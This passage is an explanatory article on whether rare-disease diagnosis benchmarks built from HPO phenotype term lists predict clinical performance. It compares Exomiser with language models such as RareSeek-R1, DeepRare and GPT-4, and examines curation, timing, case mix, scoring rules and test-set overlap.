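# External validity of clinical language-model benchmarks that use structured phenotype terms

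## Patient records, phenotype terms and external validity

Researchers usually test how well a computer program diagnoses disease by giving it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of past cases with known answers and a rule for counting how many the program gets right. In many benchmarks for rare-disease diagnosis, each case omits the patient's notes and lists standard terms for the patient's signs, symptoms and test findings, which geneticists together call the phenotype. These benchmarks are used to test both large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that read and write natural language, and older term-matching tools, which rank diseases by comparing the patient's terms with the terms on file for each disease. A benchmark's external validity is the degree to which its scores hold for the patients, records and conditions of actual use.

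A disease usually counts as rare if fewer than 1 person in 2,000 has it. There are well over 10,000 such diseases, so a doctor may never have seen a particular patient's disease, and patients wait four to eight years on average for the right diagnosis. These figures come from *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents RareSeek-R1, an LLM trained for rare diseases. In the introduction, the researchers write that public benchmarks "skew toward structured phenotypes", which are lists of terms, "rather than full clinical narratives". They believe this "inflates performance on curated inputs", meaning inputs that a person has selected and checked, "and undermines external validity in real clinics".

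Anyone can check the claim about what the benchmarks contain by opening them. The claim about inflation is harder to check. At that point, the paper supports it by citing RareBench, a public collection of term-list cases, and gives no measurement, although some of its own experiments are relevant. The claim also doesn't specify whose performance is inflated, or compared with what.

### From a note to a prompt

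It helps to follow one patient through the process. The girl in this note is invented.

> 14-month-old girl with seizures and slow development. Seizures began on day 3 of life: stiffening, up to 15 a day. No effect from phenobarbital. Stopped within two days of starting carbamazepine at 5 weeks, none since. EEG in week 1: burst suppression. Feeds slowly. Floppy, does not sit, no babble. Head size normal. Father had fits in his first month of life, then never again. Previous hospital suspected lack of oxygen at birth, but delivery was uneventful.

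An EEG records the brain's electrical activity, and burst suppression is a pattern in which short bursts of activity alternate with almost none. Suppose genetic testing later gives a diagnosis of KCNQ2-related developmental and epileptic encephalopathy, a severe epilepsy that starts soon after birth and results from a fault in the KCNQ2 gene.

To turn the note into a benchmark case, someone has to translate it into the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of coded terms for abnormal signs, symptoms and findings. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) used the December 2024 version, which has 19,034 terms. "Is-a" links arrange the terms in a hierarchy, so software can infer that a tonic seizure (the stiffening kind) is a seizure. The HPO team also maintains annotations, which list the terms associated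 with each of 8,333 rare diseases, and term-matching tools depend on these lists.

A curator translating the girl's record into phenotype terms might choose six: Seizure (HP:0001250), Global developmental delay (HP:0001263), Hypotonia, Feeding difficulties, EEG with burst suppression, and Microcephaly, marked as excluded because her head size is normal. Another curator might, equally correctly, choose a narrower term for the seizures or add one for the missing babble.

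The terms then go into a phenopacket, a standard computer-readable file that holds one patient's HPO terms, diagnosis and related data. Ladewig, Jacobsen and colleagues (2022), in *GA4GH Phenopackets*, encode the case of a child with an eye tumour, including the pressure in each eye, the drugs the child received and the side effect that ended one treatment. They name environmental exposures and social circumstances as two things the format lacks.

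In practice, curators leave many of the format's fields empty. The largest public collection, Phenopacket Store, draws on published case reports. Danis, Bamshad and colleagues (2024) explain in *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets* that its files do not use the fields for treatments and measurements, because the reports rarely give enough detail to fill them. The format also allows each feature its own age of onset, but only 4,913 of the collection's 115,291 features (4.3%) have one. The girl's response to carbamazepine would therefore be lost at this stage, even though the format could have recorded it.

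An LLM does not receive the file itself. Software fills a sentence template from it, and the Monarch Initiative, the research consortium behind the HPO, publishes the template that several benchmarks use. After a preamble that asks for a specific diagnosis and not a broad category, the girl's case would come out roughly like this:

> The proband was a 14-month old girl who presented at the age of 3 days with Seizure, Global developmental delay, Hypotonia, Feeding difficulties, and EEG with burst suppression. Microcephaly was excluded.

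The phenotype terms for the proband (the patient through whom a family comes to a geneticist's attention) omit her father's seizures, the failure of one drug and the quick success of another. These omissions matter in her case because, as Yang and colleagues point out, KCNQ2 encephalopathy and STXBP1-related encephalopathy, another genetic epilepsy, are hard to tell apart by terms alone. Both involve seizures, global developmental delay and intellectual disability. Seizures in KCNQ2 disease often respond to carbamazepine-type drugs, and variants in the same gene also cause newborn seizures that run in families and then stop. A doctor who knew this would think of KCNQ2 fairly soon on reading the note.

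Some of the lost information would have been misleading, though. Leaving out the previous hospital's suspicion of oxygen shortage, for example, prevents the program from following it.

The template also introduces an error. Because the five findings have no onset ages of their own, the sentence puts them all at day 3, including a developmental delay that nobody could have detected at that age. The prompt can also contain information that the doctor did not have. For example, Chimirri and colleagues state in their prompt that the case is a genetic disease.

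### What the score counts

To mark answers automatically, a benchmark needs a code for each disease as well as for each symptom. Three catalogues supply the disease codes. OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man) covers human genes and genetic disorders, and often has a separate number for each genetic form of what a clinician would regard as one disease. Bardet-Biedl syndrome 14, for example, is OMIM:615991. Orphanet is a reference database of rare diseases, where the girl's diagnosis is ORPHA:439218. Mondo is a disease ontology that connects equivalent entries across the other catalogues and arranges diseases from general to specific. LLMs answer in ordinary words, so software has to convert each disease name into one of these codes before comparing it with the recorded diagnosis.

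Exomiser, a widely used term-matching tool, ranks diseases or genes by how closely the patient's HPO terms resemble those on file for each; when DNA sequence data are available, it combines this similarity with a score for how rare and how damaging each genetic variant looks (*Phenotype-aware prioritisation of rare Mendelian disease variants*). Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) compared Exomiser with LLMs in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, running it in phenotype-only mode, with HPO terms and no genetic data.

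Both kinds of program return a ranked list of candidate diseases, and the usual measure is Top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k suggestions. For N cases, with $r_i$ the position of the correct diagnosis in the list for case i,

$$\text{Top-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \le k]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A list without the correct diagnosis counts 0 for every k. If KCNQ2 encephalopathy came fourth on the list for the girl, her case would be a failure for Top-1 and Top-3 and a success for Top-10. Some papers call the same quantity Recall@k.

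### Five differences between the benchmark and the clinic

Suppose a program has a Top-1 score on cases like the girl's, and a hospital wants to know how it would score on the hospital's own patients. Five things differ between the two settings.

The input form may change from a term list to a narrative, meaning running text such as a clinical note or a discharge summary. Researchers disagree about which is more realistic. In *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, Reese, Danis and colleagues (2024) disagree with Yang and colleagues and consider term lists the more appropriate test. They argue that the polished case reports other researchers give to LLMs would take many hours, if not days, to compose from ordinary records, and that privacy rules prevent hospitals from sending patients' notes to an outside company's model. The privacy argument has weakened, since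 an institution can now run a downloadable model on its own machines, as Reese and colleagues did with three medical LLMs in their later benchmark. The argument about writing time still has force, because the note about the girl is a good deal tidier than most real ones, and a journal case report is tidier still. External validity depends on the particular use, so this difference in input does not matter for a hospital that will only ever give a program term lists.

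Benchmarks and clinics also differ in how phenotype terms are chosen. In a benchmark, a person picks the terms, often from a report that gives the diagnosis, and may unintentionally favour features that fit it. In a clinic, the terms come from a busy doctor or from phenotype extraction, the automatic conversion of a narrative into Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms. Extraction software might miss the word "floppy" in a clinical note, or record a suspected oxygen shortage as a finding.

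What a record contains also depends on when it was written. The note above dates from 14 months, when most of her features were visible. A presentation-time record, containing only what doctors had documented when she first came in on day 3, would have listed seizures, perhaps poor feeding, and little else. A case description written after the genetic test may also include or emphasize details only because its author knew the diagnosis.

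Case mix is the range of diseases and patients in a test set, and their proportions. Every patient in a collection of solved genetic cases has a genetic disease, but most newborns with seizures do not. Lack of oxygen, stroke, infection and low blood sugar are more common causes than a harmful KCNQ2 variant. A program's score on the collection would not suffer if it named a rare syndrome for every baby, but on a ward most of those diagnoses would be wrong for newborns with seizures.

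Benchmarks also differ from clinical practice in how answers are scored. A benchmark compares codes, and its designers have to decide whether to accept an answer broader than the reference diagnosis. If an LLM answers "genetic epilepsy of the newborn", it would be marked wrong under a strict rule but might be accepted under a lenient one. A clinician would probably judge the answer by whether it leads to the right test.

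### Adding the differences up

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, write the gap between benchmark and deployment as a sum, with one term for each assumption that the benchmark makes about actual use. The five differences fit the same form:

$$S_{\text{clinic}} - S_{\text{benchmark}} = \Delta_{\text{form}} + \Delta_{\text{curation}} + \Delta_{\text{timing}} + \Delta_{\text{mix}} + \Delta_{\text{scoring}}$$

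The terms come from starting with the benchmark, switching one feature at a time to its clinical setting, and re-testing the program after each switch. Each Δ is the score after a switch minus the score before it, so the intermediate scores cancel and the terms always sum to the total gap. A negative Δ means that the benchmark overstated the program's performance in that respect, and a positive Δ means that the benchmark understated it. Because the terms can have either sign, a small total gap can result from two large errors in opposite directions.

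The size of each term depends on the order of the switches. Here are invented Top-1 scores, in percent, for an LLM that sees the same patients in four versions:

| | Written with hindsight | Written at presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Term list | 30 | 25 |
| Narrative | 60 | 35 |

The score rises 5 points from the benchmark (top left cell) to the clinic (bottom right). Changing the input form first takes the score from 30 to 60 to 35, so the form contributes +30 and the timing −25. Changing the timing first takes it from 30 to 25 to 35, so the timing contributes −5 and the form +10. Both accounts are correct. They differ by 20 points because hindsight raises the score more for a narrative, which has more room for a telling detail, than for a list. The form's contribution includes that extra gain only when the form changes first, while the texts still have hindsight. One study can therefore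 report a 30-point benefit from narratives and another a 10-point benefit without contradiction, if the first used texts written after the diagnosis and the second did not.

Five switches can be changed in 120 possible orders, and a full account would need scores under all 32 combinations of settings, more than any one study is likely to collect. Raman and colleagues accept this and treat the decomposition as an approximate way of ranking assumptions. They regard an assumption as robustly important when its term is large in several orders. They also include whether the person using the program acts on its advice, which the five-part sum omits because it ends at the ranked list.

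### Why the claim needs two answers

Whether curated terms overstate performance depends on the signs of some of these terms, which can differ between the two kinds of program.

A term-matching tool cannot use the girl's note, so in a clinic a person or program must still produce HPO terms for it, and $\Delta_{\text{form}}$ is zero. The quality of those terms does change, however. The tool ranks diseases by how closely the patient's terms match each disease's annotations. A curator who picks clean, typical features makes the match closer, while stray terms from an extraction program weaken it. $\Delta_{\text{curation}}$ should therefore be negative, with no gain from a richer input to offset it.

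It is much less clear what to expect from an LLM. It learned from running text and can use the carbamazepine, the father and the order of events if it receives them, so switching to the narrative could easily raise its score. But the narrative may contain hindsight, and then part of the gain would not carry over to the clinic. Experiments are also needed to show whether a badly chosen term affects an LLM less than a matching tool.

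Yang and colleagues come close to drawing this distinction. They write in their discussion that tests on phenotype terms alone underestimate the diagnostic potential of LLMs, and that tidy HPO profiles favour phenotype-driven tools. This is hard to reconcile with the sentence in their introduction if "performance" there means the performance of LLMs. The two passages are reasonably consistent if it means the performance of the matching tools, or how one kind of program performs relative to the other.

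A hospital choosing between a matching tool and an LLM may care most about whether the one that scores higher on the benchmark also does better in the clinic. Suppose the matching tool leads by 15 points on the benchmark. If its score falls 20 points in the clinic and the LLM's rises 10, the tool would trail by 15 points there.

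## How benchmarks built on phenotype terms are made and scored

In February 2026 Reese and colleagues published a comparison of this kind. The matching tool, Exomiser, ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of 5,213 cases, and the best LLM did so in 23.6%. How much of that lead would remain in a clinic depends partly on how the researchers turned published descriptions of patients into test cases and how they scored the answers.

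### From journal article to prompt

The cases come from version 0.1.14 of Phenopacket Store. Domain experts or clinicians wrote each file by hand from a published report on one patient or a group, and a clinician checked it before it was added. The 5,213 patients come from 726 publications and have 378 diseases, each caused by a fault in a single gene or by a chromosome abnormality.

Patients have 16 HPO terms on average. That figure probably includes features that doctors looked for and did not find, since more than two thirds of the patients have ten observed terms or fewer. For many patients, the curators took the terms from a table in the article rather than a written case history, and Phenopacket Store does not keep the original descriptions. So nobody can simply rerun this benchmark on narratives to see what the terms left out.

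Software leaves the recorded diagnosis out of the prompt. If a file covers several examinations, the prompt lists the features separately for each age. Reese and colleagues also tried tailored prompts on four of their seven LLMs, and reported those results because they were better. They did no other tuning and acknowledge that it might raise the scores.

The LLMs date from December 2023 to early 2025. The four general models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version), o1-preview and o1-mini (both September 2024), and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two o1 models work through a problem at length before answering. The three medical models were Meditron-70B (December 2023), its successor Meditron3-70B (July 2024) and Medfound-176B (November 2024). Exomiser was version 14.0.1 with the June 2024 release of its disease data.

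### From answer to score

To assign codes to the diseases the LLMs suggested, Reese and colleagues first looked for an exact match between each disease name and a label or synonym in Mondo. For the remaining names, a second program picked the closest Mondo entry if the similarity passed a threshold. Together, these steps gave codes to 94.0% of the suggestions, though some of the codes may be wrong.

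The other 6% of names could not earn credit. If they were correct as often as the rest and made up the same share of first-place answers, the best LLM would have lost about 1.5 points, which is small compared with a 12-point lead.

The matching rule probably matters more. Take a patient whose recorded diagnosis is geleophysic dysplasia 2, one of three genetic forms of a rare growth disorder. Without genetic data, no program has much basis for choosing between the forms, so it seems harsh to insist on the number. There are at least three ways to mark the answers:

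| Suggested diagnosis | Only the same disease counts | The broader group also counts | Every form in the group counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geleophysic dysplasia 2 | correct | correct | correct |
| Geleophysic dysplasia | wrong | correct | correct |
| Geleophysic dysplasia 1 | wrong | wrong | correct |

Reese and colleagues give two slightly inconsistent descriptions of their scoring rule. Their detailed account describes the middle rule, under which an answer is correct if it is the recorded disease, an equivalent entry, or a broader group of which the recorded disease is a close descendant. Their overview describes the most lenient rule, which treats all genetic forms of a disease such as Bardet-Biedl syndrome as equivalent.

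The difference between the middle and most lenient rules hardly affects an LLM's score, because LLMs usually name the disease group. Exomiser usually names a specific form, and faults in any of at least 22 genes can cause Bardet-Biedl syndrome, for example. If Exomiser's first ten diagnoses are all wrong forms of that syndrome, the result is a Top-1 success under the most lenient rule but not even a Top-10 success under the middle rule.

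These are the results that Reese and colleagues give in figures, in percent:

| System | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser 14.0.1 | 35.5 | 46.3 | 58.5 |
| o1-preview | 23.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| Meditron3-70B | 19 | 28 | 31 |
| Medfound-176B | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The other three general models scored between Meditron3-70B and o1-preview. Medfound's result equals about five of 5,213 patients, which suggests it mostly failed to do the task as posed. A version trained for diagnosis exists, but the researchers could not obtain it. Exomiser's lead over o1-preview grew from 12 points at Top-1 to 22 at Top-10. Exomiser also led every LLM among patients with few terms or many, and in subsets with heart, nervous-system or immune features.

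Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the HPO terms and the articles behind them may be incomplete or wrong, that they gave the LLMs no genetic information, and that they did not train any model further for the task. Even so, they describe the result as a "realistic estimate" of how LLMs would perform across rare diseases. That seems fair for a service that works from curated HPO terms, but they had no data from ordinary records to support a broader claim.

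### The same program, 8.5 points apart

Yang and colleagues ran Exomiser on the same 5,213 cases, also without DNA data, and report a Top-1 accuracy of 27.0%. That is about 440 fewer patients with the correct diagnosis ranked first than in the 35.5% result, though only the researchers differed. The gap is about 70% as large as Exomiser's lead over o1-preview.

The software may be part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues do not give Exomiser's version when they describe the tools they compared, so it may have been running on different disease data.

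Yang and colleagues also converted the diagnoses recorded in Phenopacket Store from OMIM codes to Orphanet codes, because Orphanet arranges its diseases in a hierarchy that suited their later analyses. The conversion could lower the score, because an OMIM disease with no counterpart in Orphanet could never match. It could also raise the score where Orphanet has one code for a disease that OMIM splits by gene, because even a strict comparison of codes then becomes lenient.

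The matching rule is the most likely main cause. Yang and colleagues counted only identical codes as correct in their main analyses, and also accepted the parent disease in secondary ones. They don't say which rule produced the 27.0%, but their general description suggests the strict one, which would mark Exomiser wrong whenever it found the right syndrome but the wrong form. Testing this explanation would require scoring both sets of answers under one rule. Reese and colleagues have published all of their answers, so anyone can rescore that set.

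GPT-4o extracted the disease names from each LLM response, an online service looked up their codes, and Yang and colleagues excluded any name without a code. If they deleted those names from the list, every name below moved up a place, and a correct second answer could become a Top-1 success. Under these rules, their own model, RareSeek-R1, working from memory, scored 21.0% on the 5,213 cases, 6 points behind Exomiser.

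### RareBench

*RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets LLMs four tasks, three of which use the text of hospital records. In one, the LLM extracts HPO terms from 87 records. In another, it screens 33 records for signs of three particular rare diseases, and in the third, it chooses among 77 common and rare diseases for 527 patients. The benchmark is therefore less uniform than Yang and colleagues suggest when they cite it for their claim about inflated performance.

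The remaining RareBench task is the one other researchers have taken up. The LLM must suggest ten diagnoses for each of 2,185 patients, who have 421 rare diseases between them, from the patient's phenotypes alone. Peking Union Medical College Hospital supplied 1,063 of the patients. The other 1,122 (51%) come from four public collections that contain only phenotype terms and a diagnosis for each patient. Because only the public collections are available for everyone to download, "RareBench" in later papers mostly means these lists of terms.

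More than half of those 1,122 public cases come from RAMEDIS, a database of inherited metabolic diseases. In these diseases, one abnormal laboratory value can be nearly enough to make the diagnosis. A pooled score therefore reflects performance on metabolic disease more than performance in other specialties.

Chen and colleagues also removed patients with uncertain diagnoses or fewer than three phenotypes. That is reasonable if the aim is a clean test, but the girl with KCNQ2 encephalopathy would probably have had too few phenotypes to be included on the day she first came to hospital.

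The best LLM, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4, scored 32.3% at Top-1, 45.4% at Top-3 and 58.9% at Top-10. Telling it to think step by step raised Top-1 to 33.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from the same month, scored 21.1%, and six small models with downloadable weights scored between 5.0% and 11.4%.

These figures are not directly comparable with newer ones under the same name. Yang and colleagues report 35.3% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, an apparent gain of three points in almost two years. But they used 1,197 cases, made up of the public ones and 75 from the Beijing hospital, and scored the answers their own way. On the same cases, Exomiser scored 23.2%, 12 points below GPT-5, though by Top-10 it was level (57.5%) with RareSeek-R1 (57.7%), the best system in the test. Reese and colleagues had found a gap of almost the same size in Exomiser's favour, using an older LLM, other patients and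 another scoring rule.

### DeepRare's seven collections

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, tested DeepRare, a system in which an LLM (by default DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024) directs a set of tools. DeepRare searches the web and disease databases, looks for similar patients in a bank of past cases, runs older diagnostic programs, and checks its draft list of diagnoses before answering. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues report an average Recall@1 (Top-1 accuracy) of 57.18% from HPO terms alone. The runner-up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in extended-thinking mode (February 2025), averaged 33.39%.

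The average covers seven public collections, four of them from RareBench:

| Collection | Cases | Diseases | Mean HPO terms | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 40 | 17 | 12.2 | published articles |
| LIRICAL | 370 | 252 | 14.3 | published articles |
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 74 | 10.1 | submissions by researchers |
| HMS | 88 | 39 | 19.4 | outpatient clinic in Hannover |
| MyGene2 | 146 | 58 | 7.9 | families, clinicians and researchers sharing data |
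| DDD | 2,283 | 2,150 | 18.0 | database of gene–disease links |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | 1,875 | 355 | 10.1 | discharge summaries from a Boston hospital |

DeepRare's 57.18% average weights each collection equally, so the 40 MME cases, where it scored 70%, count as much as the 2,283 DDD cases, where it scored 43%. Weighting every case equally gives about 43.7% for DeepRare and 28.3% for Claude, which reduces DeepRare's lead from 24 points to 15.

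The figure for Claude is a little doubtful. In the full results, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 have identical scores on DDD at Recall@1, Recall@3 and Recall@5, to two decimal places. That is very unlikely to happen by chance with 2,283 cases, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.

The "cases" in DDD may not be patients. Zhao and colleagues downloaded lists of phenotype terms and associated genes from Gene2Phenotype, a database in which curators record which genes cause which diseases. The resulting set has 2,283 cases for 2,150 diseases, with 18 terms per case. With barely more than one case per disease, it looks much more like a set of disease descriptions than a set of patients. If so, about 42% of the test measures whether a program can name a disease from its summary, which is easier than diagnosing a patient and a rather different skill.

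For MIMIC-IV-Rare, GPT-4o flagged hospital stays as involving a rare disease based on their billing codes, and software extracted the phenotype terms from the discharge summaries with no curator involved. DeepRare scored 29% on these cases, its lowest result.

A term list can also contain information that a diagnostic test should withhold. In one failure that Zhao and colleagues print, the patient's terms include focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a pattern of kidney scarring that is also the recorded diagnosis, though DeepRare still ranked a different disease first. The terms for a baby with a disorder of ammonia metabolism include "Neonatal death".

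Zhao and colleagues scored the answers by giving GPT-4o the five suggested diseases and the recorded diagnosis, and asking for the position of the match, or "No" if none matched. They describe a check of its reliability in their supplement. Their prompt has no rule about broader disease groups, so GPT-4o had to decide whether "geleophysic dysplasia" counts as a match for geleophysic dysplasia type 2. Some recorded diagnoses list several diseases, including one patient's list of five linked to the same gene, and the prompt does not specify whether naming one of them is enough.

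Zhao and colleagues conclude that LLMs consistently beat traditional diagnostic tools on HPO terms, which seems to contradict Reese and colleagues. The results differ partly because the two studies compared LLMs with different traditional tools. On HPO terms, Zhao and colleagues tested PhenoBrain, which averaged 26.78%, and PubCaseFinder, which averaged 22.78%. They included Exomiser only in a separate comparison where the programs also had DNA data.

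All the LLMs in these four studies date from 2023 to 2025, and GPT-5 is the newest general model, so none of the scores describes a model of late 2026. The ranking changed a lot between o1-preview and GPT-5, even allowing for the change of test. Exomiser's lead on Phenopacket Store should therefore be read as a lead over the LLMs of 2024 and early 2025.

### Why researchers use term lists

Privacy is one advantage of term lists. Because the Phenopacket Store patients had already appeared in journals, Reese and colleagues needed no ethics approval and could publish every prompt and response. Hospital records are harder to use. Doctors in Beijing had to check each record before Chen and colleagues could upload its text. Zhao and colleagues did not send records from their Shanghai hospital to outside companies' models, so they could test only locally run models on those records.

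Size is another reason to use phenotype terms. Reese and colleagues reviewed 36 earlier studies of LLM diagnosis and found that the median study had 78 cases. Chen and colleagues point out that short lists of terms also cost less to process.

The reason Reese and colleagues develop most fully is that scoring is reproducible. In 34 of the 36 studies, people judged whether the LLM's answer was right, and such judgements vary. In one study of 80 published hospital cases, two scorers agreed on only 66% of the scores. Near misses are hard to score. In one of these cases, the correct diagnosis was a pregnancy-related heart attack, and GPT-4 suggested a different heart complication of pregnancy, peripartum cardiomyopathy, which is a weakening of the heart muscle around childbirth. A program that compares codes will score that answer the same way every time.

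This last argument supports coded answers but not coded inputs. Yang and colleagues give LLMs the full text of hospital records and mark the answers by code, so a benchmark can combine narrative inputs with reproducible marking. Marking by code still requires judgement, which researchers exercise once, when they choose the catalogue and the rule. The two scores for Exomiser suggest how much that choice can affect the results.

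The privacy argument has a similar limit. Privacy is a reason to use published cases, but these often include a narrative too. Such narratives have their own problems.

The strongest reason to use term lists is that they allow comparison with older tools, which cannot read clinical notes. If one program received the terms and another the notes, a difference in score could come from the program or from the information. Giving both the same terms removes that ambiguity, but neither program then works as it would in practice, because the LLM lacks the notes and Exomiser lacks the DNA data. Reese and colleagues mention that Exomiser with sequence data ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme. A phenotype-only comparison is fair in that it restricts both programs to the same information, but a laboratory choosing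 between them would want to see each tested with all the data it can use.

### Do the answers come from the same articles as the questions?

Exomiser relies on HPO annotations, many of which curators take from published reports. The test cases also come from published reports, and if the same reports supply both, the test is partly circular.

Suppose an article describes ten patients with a newly discovered disease, three of whom happen to have a cleft palate. An HPO curator adds cleft palate to the disease's features, and another curator turns the same ten patients into phenopackets. When Exomiser is run on one of the three, it compares that patient with a disease profile built partly from that patient's own features, so cleft palate counts as a match even if it is coincidental. A new patient with the same disease would not have this advantage.

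Reese and colleagues do not say whether the annotations behind Exomiser's June 2024 data draw on any of the 726 articles used for their test cases, so it is not known whether the two overlap or by how much. Some overlap is likely. The Monarch Initiative develops the HPO, Mondo and Exomiser, and Danis, who led the paper on Phenopacket Store, also co-wrote the benchmark paper. More importantly, some of these diseases are so rare that only a few articles describe them, so the annotations and the test cases have few sources to draw on. Anyone could count the overlap, since the HPO's annotation file gives a source for each entry and the phenopackets identify the articles behind them.

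Reese and colleagues discount a Top-10 score of 69.3% for another system, RDguru, because its developers had trained it on the same 238 cases.

LLMs have a similar problem because their training text can include the articles. RareSeek-R1's training material contained 30,101 case reports from PubMed Central, a public archive of medical papers, and 34,666 synthetic patients that Yang and colleagues generated from HPO annotations and Orphanet's disease descriptions. They describe removing duplicate and incomplete reports, but do not mention removing reports that Phenopacket Store also uses. A term list makes a familiar case somewhat harder to recognize because it omits the original wording, but it keeps any unusual combination of features.

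When Yang and colleagues let RareSeek-R1 look up diseases in a database that includes the HPO annotations, its Top-1 accuracy on the 5,213 cases rose from 21.0% to 41.4%. Most of that gain may be legitimate, since doctors can look things up too, but the result doesn't show how much came from general information about the disease and how much from descriptions based on the same patients being tested.

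Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without access to DeepRare's bank of past cases, which excludes exact copies of the test patients but not very similar cases. Access raised Recall@1 from 2.5% to 62.5% on MME and from 35.5% to 70.0% on RAMEDIS, which they attribute to the bank holding substantially similar cases for both collections. On HMS, for which the bank holds few similar cases, the score stayed at 47.7%. They also assembled a set of 153 hospital patients whose diseases were missing from the bank. For these patients, with DeepSeek-V3 as the LLM, the case search added less than 5 points.

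## What is lost when a clinical note becomes a list of terms

Benchmarks supply lists of phenotype terms, but almost nobody writes such lists in ordinary care. According to *Pheno+*, a paper on software that helps clinicians choose HPO terms, doctors record a patient's findings as free text across many notes by different authors. An LLM can read either those notes or a list of terms made from them, so researchers can test it on the same patients with each format and compare its scores.

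### What a list keeps and what it drops

A prompt made only of phenotype terms can contain very little. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) builds each prompt from a phenopacket, using only HPO codes and their standard labels, with a median of 15 terms per case. It excludes everything else because other fields, such as the publication reference or the archive path, can reveal the answer. This is sensible in a test, but it also removes any treatment or history the file might hold.

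Lists preserve negative findings well, while a hurried note may leave out many of them. The same corpus records 132,795 features as absent and 92,068 as present. The labels can also hint at the diagnosis, since in 34.7% of the cases a symptom label shares a word with the name of the disease.

A list of terms loses the exact values of measurements because it turns them into categories. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, quote a description of a girl who at six had a verbal IQ of 73 and a performance IQ of 58. The HPO sorts intellectual disability into IQ bands, and the first score falls in the borderline band and the second in the mild band. A curator has to choose one band, list both without explanation or use the general term. Terms for laboratory results usually record only "elevated" or "decreased",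 not by how much.

A list of terms also loses the order in which features appeared. In Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, development is usually normal until after the seizures begin, but a list containing "Seizure" and "Global developmental delay" doesn't show which came first. Few features in Phenopacket Store include the age of onset that would show the order.

The HPO describes abnormalities, so it is hard to code evidence such as a drug that worked, an operation or a chemical at the father's workplace. Information about relatives tends to be lost too, because a term list normally describes one person.

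### How much of the evidence has no term

Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much of this uncoded evidence their rare-disease LLM, RareSeek-R1, uses. For every hospital record in their main test set that the model diagnosed correctly, they had another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, read the reasoning RareSeek-R1 wrote before answering and pick out the clinical features that contributed to the answer. They then looked up each feature in the HPO's online search service and counted those without a match as non-HPO evidence. In the median patient, 23.1% of the features had no match (interquartile range 11.8% to 40.0%).

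The unmatched features fell mainly into seven categories:

| Type of non-HPO evidence | Share of unmatched features (%) |
|---|---|
| Scans and other imaging | 26.5 |
| Treatments and procedures | 23.0 |
| Tests of how well the body functions | 17.7 |
| Laboratory values | 9.1 |
| Findings from genetic and molecular tests | 8.2 |
| Examination of tissue samples | 7.2 |
| Surroundings, habits and exposures | 5.4 |

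One treatment that serves as a clue is sildenafil, which doctors often prescribe for high pressure in the lung arteries. The unmatched share averaged over 40% in three diseases: Langerhans cell histiocytosis, in which certain immune cells multiply abnormally, and the childhood cancers retinoblastoma and neuroblastoma. This makes sense, since doctors diagnose these diseases largely from scans and biopsies.

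The 23.1% probably overstates how much the vocabulary cannot express, because a failed search does not prove that no term exists. Imaging findings top the table, but many of them have HPO codes. Yang and colleagues list subependymal nodules (small growths in the brain) and cardiac rhabdomyoma (a heart tumour) among the HPO features that best predict the model's diagnosis of tuberous sclerosis, and doctors usually find both on scans. One of their examples of non-phenotypic evidence is a mass inside the eye on a CT scan, which a curator could code as a tumour of the eye.

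The method has other weaknesses. An LLM's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what produced its answer. DeepSeek-R1 also saw the diagnosis and a description of the disease while choosing the features, which may have led it towards textbook signs. Some of the evidence might also be missing when a doctor most needs help. Another of the examples is A3243G, a mutation in mitochondrial DNA, and the search for a diagnosis is nearly over once a laboratory has reported it.

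Even if the figure is accurate, more than three quarters of the typical patient's features have a term. One might therefore expect an LLM to lose some of its accuracy when given a list of terms, but not most of it.

### GPT-4 and the journal cases

In summer 2023, Reese and colleagues compared the two forms in the paper where they called term lists the more appropriate test. They used 75 diagnostic cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 and 2022. For the narrative version, GPT-4 received the first doctor's account of the patient word for word, often a page or more. For the terms version, a text-mining program extracted the HPO terms from that account, and a template put them into plain sentences, grouped under the original time phrases, such as "three months before admission".

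In July, GPT-4 included the correct diagnosis somewhere in its answer for 38.7% of the narratives and 10.7% of the term versions. The researchers thought the narrative style itself might have helped GPT-4, or the extraction might have lost essential information. To test the second explanation, they added by hand the past illnesses, family history, current treatments and abnormal laboratory findings that the program had missed. By the time they ran the new prompts in August, OpenAI had replaced the GPT-4 version they had used, so they also reran the narratives.

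| Input (percent of 75 cases) | July: listed | July: ranked first | August: listed | August: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original narrative | 38.7 | 17.3 | 21.3 | 10.6 |
| Terms, time periods in random order | 10.7 | 4.0 | not run | not run |
| Terms, time periods in order | not run | not run | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Terms in order, plus manual additions | not run | not run | 13.3 | 10.6 |

The paper is inconsistent about the August narratives. Another passage counts 19 correct answers (25.3%) and not 16 (21.3%).

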